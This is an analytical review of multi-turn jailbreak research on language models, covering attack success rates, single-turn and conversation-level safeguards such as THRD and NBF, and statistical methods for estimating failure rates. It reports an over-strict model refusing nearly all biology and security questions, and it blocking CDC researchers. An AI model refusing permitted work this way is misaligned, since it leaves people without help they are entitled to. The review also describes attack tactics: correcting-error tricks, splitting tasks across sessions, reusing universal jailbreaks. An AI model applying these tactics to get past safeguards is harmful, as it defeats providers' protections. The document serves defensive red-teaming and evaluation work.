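Success rates varied much less between strategies than between models. Averaged over all 15 models, Crescendo succeeded least often (20%) and role-play most often (30%). Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least resistant models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

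These rates are percentages of attacks, whereas most of the rates in earlier sections are percentages of behaviours. Each model usually faced five attacks in each category for which Conley and Chang give totals. If all five had the same goal, a success rate of 11% per attack could mean that attackers achieved anywhere from 11% to 56% of their goals against Claude Opus 4.5.

### The model and the filters around it

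A refusal can come from the model or from a filter that blocks the model's answer, and an outside tester often can't tell which. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat their rates for closed models as measurements of the whole system. Even a tester who uses an API, as Cisco did, may encounter filters that the provider runs behind it.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's two releases are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers. Running the same attack on both would show how much protection the classifiers add to the model's own resistance.

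In the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude's own website improved Mythos 5.1's behaviour, so a customer who writes a different system prompt may get a less careful model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1 with its classifiers in place.

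Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with attackers' methods, and rated the model comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 in safety. Such comparisons show whether a developer's models are improving on its own tests, but not how often attacks succeed. In Cisco's tests, 13% of multi-turn attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded.

Filters also block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Vals AI, which independently tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its questions about biology and cybersecurity. The model also refused about 35% of the long tasks in another test, Agents' Last Exam.

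After many of these refusals, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. On Agents' Last Exam the switch happened in the middle of a task, and only a separate log recorded it. A red-teamer who missed that log could mistake Opus's answers for Fable's. Strict safeguards also affect people with urgent work. According to The Next Web, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

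### Safeguards that check one turn

Li and colleagues sort safeguards by how much they observe. The narrowest kind checks only the current message, the reply or both. Many published classifiers work this way, including Meta's Llama Guard.

Ma and colleagues compared two such checks, PROACT and SAGE, with their own method, THRD, which also considers earlier turns. The table shows X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench behaviours, as judged by GPT-4o. It also shows how often each model refused questions from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

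| Safeguard | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3 8B | Harmless questions refused, Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless questions refused, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.7% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| PROACT (one turn) | 63.5% | 47.4% | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| SAGE (one turn) | 86.2% | 17.5% | 61.2% | 99.6% |
| THRD (whole conversation) | 4.0% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 18.8% |

SAGE stopped most attacks on Llama only by making it refuse almost everything in XSTest. PROACT lowered Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 92.9% to 79.2%.

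Zhang and colleagues tested two other safeguards of this kind against CrescendoX. Backtranslation infers a likely user request from the model's reply, then checks whether the model would refuse that request. Aligner is a second model that corrects replies. On Llama 3 70B, CrescendoX succeeded on 89% of behaviours without either safeguard and about 79% with either one. On GPT-4o, Aligner lowered the rate from 84% to 80%, while Backtranslation didn't lower it.

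### Safeguards that read the whole conversation

THRD gives each message a score, R, from 1 to 5 for how risky it looks. Another step reads the conversation for signs of escalation, and a third checks whether the previous reply could help an attacker. The program combines them as follows:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1) / 4) · √(α·J_h² + β·J_r²)

J_h is a fixed penalty if the conversation looked unsafe at the previous turn, and zero otherwise. J_r works the same way for the previous reply, and α and β are weights. The bracket reduces the influence of the past as the current message becomes more suspicious. At R = 5 the past no longer counts, because the current message alone is reason enough to act.

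Suppose the square root is 2 when both warnings are present. The customer asks the chatbot to turn its own description of the sauce into a card for home cooks, a request that looks fairly innocent (R = 2). At the start of a conversation, F would be 2. After a series of questions that led the chatbot to reveal the proportions, F would be 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5.

THRD answers normally when the total is low, answers under safety constraints when it is medium, and refuses when it is high. After a refusal, it refuses every later message in that conversation. It also adds a penalty when the total has risen over three turns. As written, the rule requires only that the total has not fallen, so three equally harmless questions in a row would also trigger it.

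On both models, THRD refused only 2.8 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless questions than the unprotected model did. But XSTest consists of separate questions, so it can't measure how false alarms build up over a conversation. If each harmless message had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, about one in ten harmless ten-turn conversations would end in a permanent refusal. An attacker could escape the refusal by opening a new chat, or by deleting the refused message if the service doesn't keep its own record.

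Ma and colleagues report that THRD first refused more than 70% of the attacks at the second turn or later. This fits their argument that a safeguard needs the conversation history, although some of those later messages may have been suspicious even without that history. They tested THRD only on two small, older models, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

Defences that read the whole conversation can still fail. Zhang and colleagues also tested NBF, which tracks a conversation and is designed to stop it before it becomes unsafe. NBF reduced CrescendoX's success rate by three to five percentage points, to 84% of behaviours with Llama 3 70B and 81% with GPT-4o. NBF and THRD were tested against different attacks, so these results don't show which is better.

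TurnGate decides at each turn whether to let the conversation continue. During training it receives a reward for each decision, so it can learn when to step in as well as whether to. Wei and colleagues trained it nearly as well using only the current turn's reward as using rewards from the whole rest of the conversation. They compared versions of TurnGate with one another, so this result doesn't show how many attacks it stops.

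Developers can also train the target model on multi-turn attacks, as in MTSA, so that the model itself judges the conversation. This protection comes with the weights when someone downloads the model, unlike a filter that runs on the provider's computers. It works best against attacks that resemble those in the training data.

### Linking separate sessions

Mascellino reported that some criminals split a task across several chats, which a safeguard that reads each chat separately can miss. A wider safeguard could group chats by account and check whether the answers together provide something forbidden.

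The case for linking sessions rests mainly on reasoning about how the attacks work. Li and colleagues ran experiments on attacks within a single conversation, but analysed attacks across sessions without testing them. After hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, OpenAI banned the accounts involved, according to The Next Web. The bans are evidence that a provider can act on whole accounts, but they don't show how many attacks go undetected when split across sessions.

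False alarms could be a greater problem here than within a single chat. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile and the safeguard wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 100 innocent accounts for each hostile one, even if it caught every attacker. Attackers can also use several accounts, and the provider has to keep and compare conversations that users may consider private.

### Persistence and effort

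These results could mean that current models still fail if an attacker keeps trying. Every model in the three studies failed at least sometimes, and Wei and colleagues raised the attack success rate on all of their targets by adding only a few turns. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told reporters that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

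The other reading is that the best-defended systems now take much more work to jailbreak. The evidence comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that this effort is the time testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, put the times at ten minutes and seven hours in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

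The UK AI Security Institute's evidence supports both readings, because its testers eventually broke every system they tested. In February 2026, the institute announced that an automated method had found gaps even in the best-defended systems.

The extra effort also depends on the kind of harm. Davies reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biological risks, while HarmBench mostly covers other harms, so the high success rates on HarmBench and the long jailbreak times in the institute's tests measure largely different defences. Davies attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards, since differences in models' capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

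Cisco's five turns and the institute's five hours can both be correct, because the turns are the length of a conversation that worked, while the hours include everything the testers tried before they succeeded. The Next Web doesn't mention how many of Cisco's conversations failed or how useful the answers would have been to someone trying to build a weapon. The institute's testers were also looking for a method that works on many requests, which is harder than getting a single answer.

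Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it in minutes until the provider blocks it. Unless the provider notices quickly, only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed systems, so an attacker who doesn't need the most capable model can save most of that time by choosing one.

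## The case for cheaper and more complete search

A tester who has jailbroken a model still doesn't know how many other ways there are to do it. Several papers on multi-turn attacks conclude that testers need better search. Their argument has three premises:

1. Existing methods try only a few of the possible conversations.
2. The untried conversations contain failures that the known ones don't reveal.
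3. Testing budgets are limited.

Red teaming therefore needs search that costs less and reaches further.

Liu and colleagues make most of this argument in their paper on the bee-colony search. They criticize earlier methods for attacking the same request repeatedly without exploring the attack space systematically, and they say that training attackers or trying every strategy takes too many resources. Song and colleagues argue that a test set with few topics can miss weaknesses in the others. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) show how few of the possible conversations a test set can cover, using an example of 20 conversations of five questions each. Those 100 questions could form 100⁵, or ten billion, five-question sequences, and some of the untested ones might succeed.

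### Do untried conversations contain new failures?

The first premise is true, but it matters only if the untried conversations differ from the tried ones. Most of the ten billion sequences could be rearrangements of a few tricks.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a large pool of strategies helps. They compared the message generators of X-Teaming and Crescendo, using X-Teaming's rules for everything else. X-Teaming's generator followed a different plan from its pool in each run, while Crescendo's kept the same general strategy and relied on randomness in the attacker model's wording. The researchers ran each generator up to 15 times per behaviour, stopping at the first success. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within a few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more slowly and ended at about the same rate.

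The researchers also measured how similar in meaning the messages from different runs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. With Llama 3 70B as the target, the opening messages scored 0.784 for Crescendo and 0.756 for X-Teaming, so X-Teaming's plans made the openings slightly more varied. Over all turns, both methods averaged 0.784. The conversations may converge because they all lead towards the same forbidden behaviour.

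Zhang and colleagues conclude that random sampling from a fixed strategy can cover the attack space effectively. Their results support the narrower conclusion that an attacker doesn't need a pool of strategies to elicit each behaviour once. They stopped after the first success, so the experiment can't show whether the two generators found the same weaknesses, or how many more each would have found.

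Short effective horizons also suggest that the useful part of the attack space is smaller than it looks. Twenty strategies give 3.4 million possible sequences of up to five turns, but only 8,420 of up to three. Wei and colleagues suggest that future methods could search for these shorter paths directly. But a short attack that is easy to repeat may still be hard to find.

The best evidence for the second premise concerns topics. Song and colleagues tested two defences, X-Boundary and NBF, on their MultiBreak conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 18% with X-Boundary and to 24% with NBF. Without a defence, hacking was among the five categories with the highest success rates. With either defence, it was among the lowest, while risky medical, legal or financial advice remained among the highest. A tester who looked only at hacking would therefore have overestimated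 both defences. This is a good reason to test more topics, but it doesn't show that trying more sequences of strategies on one topic would reveal much.

### Which cost should fall?

Liu and colleagues measure cost in queries. They also call GALA expensive, saying that it trains a dedicated attacker model, but it does not.

A method that saves one resource can use more of another. A trained attacker may need few queries per attack, but only after using tens of thousands during training. Human experts send few messages but take much longer to write them. People also have to check the results, and if a search produces 1,000 suspicious replies that each take two minutes to read, a reviewer needs more than 33 hours.

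The number of queries is a poor guide to computing cost because some attacker models cost more to run than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) considered a tester choosing between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate questions, and assumed that Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much. In one case, generating ten times as many questions with Haiku was the better choice. The researchers used small samples from both models to predict which would find the more dangerous question for the same money. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

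The third premise is therefore true for almost any tester, but testers need to save different things. An outsider who pays for each query may want fewer queries, while a developer with plenty of computers but few reviewers may gain more from a search that produces fewer duplicates and false alarms.

### Three goals of red teaming

Liu and colleagues write that maximising the attack success rate exposes weaknesses comprehensively. This claim combines three different goals: finding one failure, listing distinct failures, and estimating how likely a failure is.

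Suppose two testers attack a restaurant chatbot that guards 50 recipes. The first obtains all 50, a success rate of 100%, by guessing the quantities wrong and letting the chatbot correct them. The restaurant could stop all these attacks by fixing one weakness. The second tester obtains only 30, a success rate of 60%, but uses six different tricks and so shows the restaurant six weaknesses to fix.

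Neither percentage is an estimate of how often customers will get a recipe, because both testers chose their messages to succeed. A high success rate shows only that an attacker can find at least one failure for many behaviours. The rate doesn't rise when the attacker finds a second way to elicit the same behaviour, so it can't measure how complete a search is.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of possible attacks, or of the distinct ways a model fails, that a search has reached. A tester with a fixed list of strategies can calculate the share of attacks tried, but it is usually tiny and a poor guide to the share of failures found. Nobody can calculate the share of failures found, because the total includes undiscovered ones, so researchers measure how varied the attacks are instead.

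Song and colleagues sort conversations into 26 topics and calculate

D = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where p_i is the share of conversations on topic i and K is 26. The score is 1 if every topic has an equal share and 0 if all the conversations are on one topic. If there were four topics and the conversations were split equally between two of them, D would be 0.5. MultiBreak scores 0.942, compared with 0.680 to 0.843 for four older test sets.

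This score doesn't measure how the attacks work. A tester who used the same trick equally often on all 26 topics would get a perfect 1. Selecting conversations for success can also shift the balance of topics. Risky regulated advice made up 8% of the original requests in MultiBreak but 25% of the final conversations, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Song and colleagues attribute such shifts to differences in difficulty.

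Measures of wording or meaning can be misleading because two versions of the same trick can use very different language, and two similar messages may exploit different weaknesses.

Quality-diversity search looks for attacks that are varied as well as effective. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the need for variety: a search that maximises a single harmfulness score can keep selecting the same family of attacks. MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, instead keeps the highest-scoring attack of each kind in a grid. The program takes an attack from the grid, changes it and tries it on the target model. It then puts the new attack in the cell for its kind if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring attack. Rainbow Teaming applied this method to language models in 2024.

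*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) sorts attacks into a grid of 252 cells, defined by six strategies, six ways of encoding text and seven categories of harm. Each cell holds one attack. "Multi-turn" is only one of the six strategies, so all multi-turn attacks share 42 cells. If Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door produced attacks with the same encoding and category of harm, the grid would keep only the one with the higher score. The grid also has too few cells to hold a successful attack for each of the 400 HarmBench behaviours that the search draws on. The study's attack success rate is the share of attacks in the grid that succeed, so it isn't comparable with success rates measured as a share of behaviours.

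The labels on the cells can help a developer sort the results. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of the text of prompts, which narrows the search space but produces attacks that people can understand and group. But the designer chooses the labels before the search, so a model may fail for the same reason in many cells or for several reasons in one.

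*T-MAP* (2026), a quality-diversity search for attacks on AI agents, acknowledges that filling a grid is not a definitive measure of diversity. In its experiments, a competing method filled many cells, but mostly with partial successes. *T-MAP* therefore also measures how much the agents' actions and the prompts' wording and meaning vary. Measuring actions is useful because they show what the agent did wrong. For a developer, though, two attacks are distinct if fixing one leaves the other working, and none of these measures tests that.

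### Estimating the chance of failure

A tester can also learn from attacks that fail. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of p after n failures, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If n independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 attempts to get the sauce recipe all fail, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At a rate of 0.1%, the model would still leak the recipe about 1,000 times in a million similar conversations.

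If the judge misses one in five real successes, the limit after 300 apparent failures rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

More importantly, the limit on the success rate applies only to attacks generated the way the tester generated them. If every run came from a program that poses as a home cook, the limit doesn't cover one that poses as a caterer. It also doesn't cover an adversary who studies the failures and invents a different approach.

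Wang and colleagues extend this kind of estimate to conversations, in a method they call statistical certification. For each of 68 harmful goals, they prepared 100 related questions and linked those with similar but not nearly identical meanings. They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation at random:

- Choose questions at random, and add a known jailbreak text to a question with a probability of 20%.
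- Follow a path of linked questions.
- Follow such a path, but end with a question close to the harmful goal.
- Move towards the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, used GPT-4o as the judge, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a harmful reply. The table shows the median lower and upper limits across the 40 cybercrime goals for three of the four methods.

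| Target model | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | Linked questions | Questions chosen after each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–7% |

Fifty conversations without a harmful reply would give the upper limit of 7% for Nova Premier. The rule of three gives 6% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while these intervals put 2.5% at each end.

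The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show how much the estimate depends on the attacker. A tester who used only random questions would have estimated a much lower risk than one who chose each question after seeing the previous reply, though each estimate can be right for its own attacker. The last column also shows that a guarantee can cover an attacker who adapts, provided the tester specifies the rule for adapting in advance. The medians do not show the most dangerous goals, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier.

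Wang and colleagues also compared these intervals with the success rates of fixed five-question scripts. In 173 of 1,632 combinations of model, goal and sampling method (about 11%), the interval's lower limit was more than five percentage points above the scripts' rate. This is some evidence that fixed scripts can understate the risk, but in most combinations the wider sample didn't clearly show that they did.

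They argue that certification reveals far more than a fixed test set. If the lower limit on the failure rate is 40% and the ten billion sequences are equally likely, at least four billion of them would lead to harmful replies. But those conversations could all exploit the same few weaknesses, so a good estimate of the failure rate doesn't replace a list of distinct failures.

Rare failures are harder to estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower limit of zero on the probability of a harmful reply from models with safety training, because such replies are so rare. Its method steers the model towards harmful text to get a better limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a source where harmful ones are more common and corrects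 for the difference. If a reply is 1,000 times as likely from that source as from the target model, it counts as one-thousandth of a reply. The experiments cover single messages. Extending the method to conversations would require a model of how users respond, so the estimate would again depend on the assumed attacker.

Guarantees for separate turns also weaken quickly when combined. If a model has at least a 99% chance of responding safely at every turn, whatever came before, multiplying these lower bounds guarantees only about a 90% chance that it stays safe for ten turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to get a stronger guarantee by dividing conversations into groups with similar meanings and calculating separate limits for staying within a group and for moving between groups.

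### Forecasting from small samples

Forecasting tries to predict the results of a large test from a small one. Jones and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, measure how likely each test question is to produce a particular harmful output, even if the model nearly always refuses. They then look at the most dangerous questions. If p is a question's probability of producing the output, they convert it to

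ψ = −log(−log p)

The researchers take the ten highest values of ψ and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of how rare a value that high is. They extend the line to predict how dangerous the worst question in a much larger set will be.

One test used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful but imprecise, because a forecast of 1% could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, which can be much lower than the probability of any harmful answer.

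The forecasts assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt. The target models date from 2024. The largest forecast covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, but widely used models answer billions.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of behaviours that an attacker will elicit with more attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that the chance of success differs between behaviours and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. From n attempts per behaviour, it predicts the success rate after N attempts:

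ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)^α

The value of α comes from the number of successes for each behaviour. Suppose 60% of recipes have leaked after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the predicted share is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. A larger α means the remaining recipes leak faster, although one passage in the paper states the reverse.

Feng and colleagues tested three single-message attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 HarmBench behaviours. SABER used 100 attempts per behaviour to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method had an error of 12.04 points, partly because it assumed that a behaviour was impossible to elicit if 100 attempts had failed.

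The forecasts can change which attack looks most dangerous. On GPT-4.1 mini, Best-of-N jailbreaking started with a lower success rate than ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, Best-of-N had succeeded on 93% of behaviours, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

In principle, SABER could treat each complete conversation as one attempt. The runs would have to be independent, which rules out attackers such as GALA that learn from earlier runs. Its estimates also apply only to the attacker, target model, judge and set of behaviours tested. Within those limits, forecasting can reduce the number of runs needed to measure risk, but it does not find new attacks.

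### Misleading judges and helping attackers

A more powerful search can also find more replies that the judge misclassifies. In the Gemma study, the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, scores every reply from 0 to 1. A reply that is harmful but unrelated to the request gets 0.7, which is enough to count as a success. The same judge guides the search and measures the final result, so the search could fill the grid with misclassified replies. As the search becomes cheaper, checking its results with a second judge or by hand will take up a larger share of the cost.

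Jones and colleagues raise a related objection, that a direct search for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. The concern about rare failures is stronger for accidents than for deliberate attacks. Ordinary customers may never ask for a recipe in a strange sequence of questions, but an attacker with the same search program can find the sequence and use it repeatedly.

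Better search can therefore help real attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that adversaries could use their method to look for harmful replies more systematically, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk. Both groups consider their work useful for defence. Many criminals seem to succeed with simple methods, judging by the attackers' logs that Talos examined, so a lack of good algorithms may not be their main obstacle. But a search that needs fewer queries would give a provider fewer chances to notice an attack.

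An attacker usually needs only one failure, so cheaper ways of finding the first success help attackers at least as much as testers. A list of distinct weaknesses is more useful to a developer than to an attacker, because the developer can fix them before anyone publishes the attacks. A reliable estimate of the failure rate helps a developer decide whether a model is ready for release, but does little to help an attacker break it. The case for better search is therefore strongest for methods that list distinct failures or estimate how likely they are, and a higher attack success rate is weak evidence that a method does either better.
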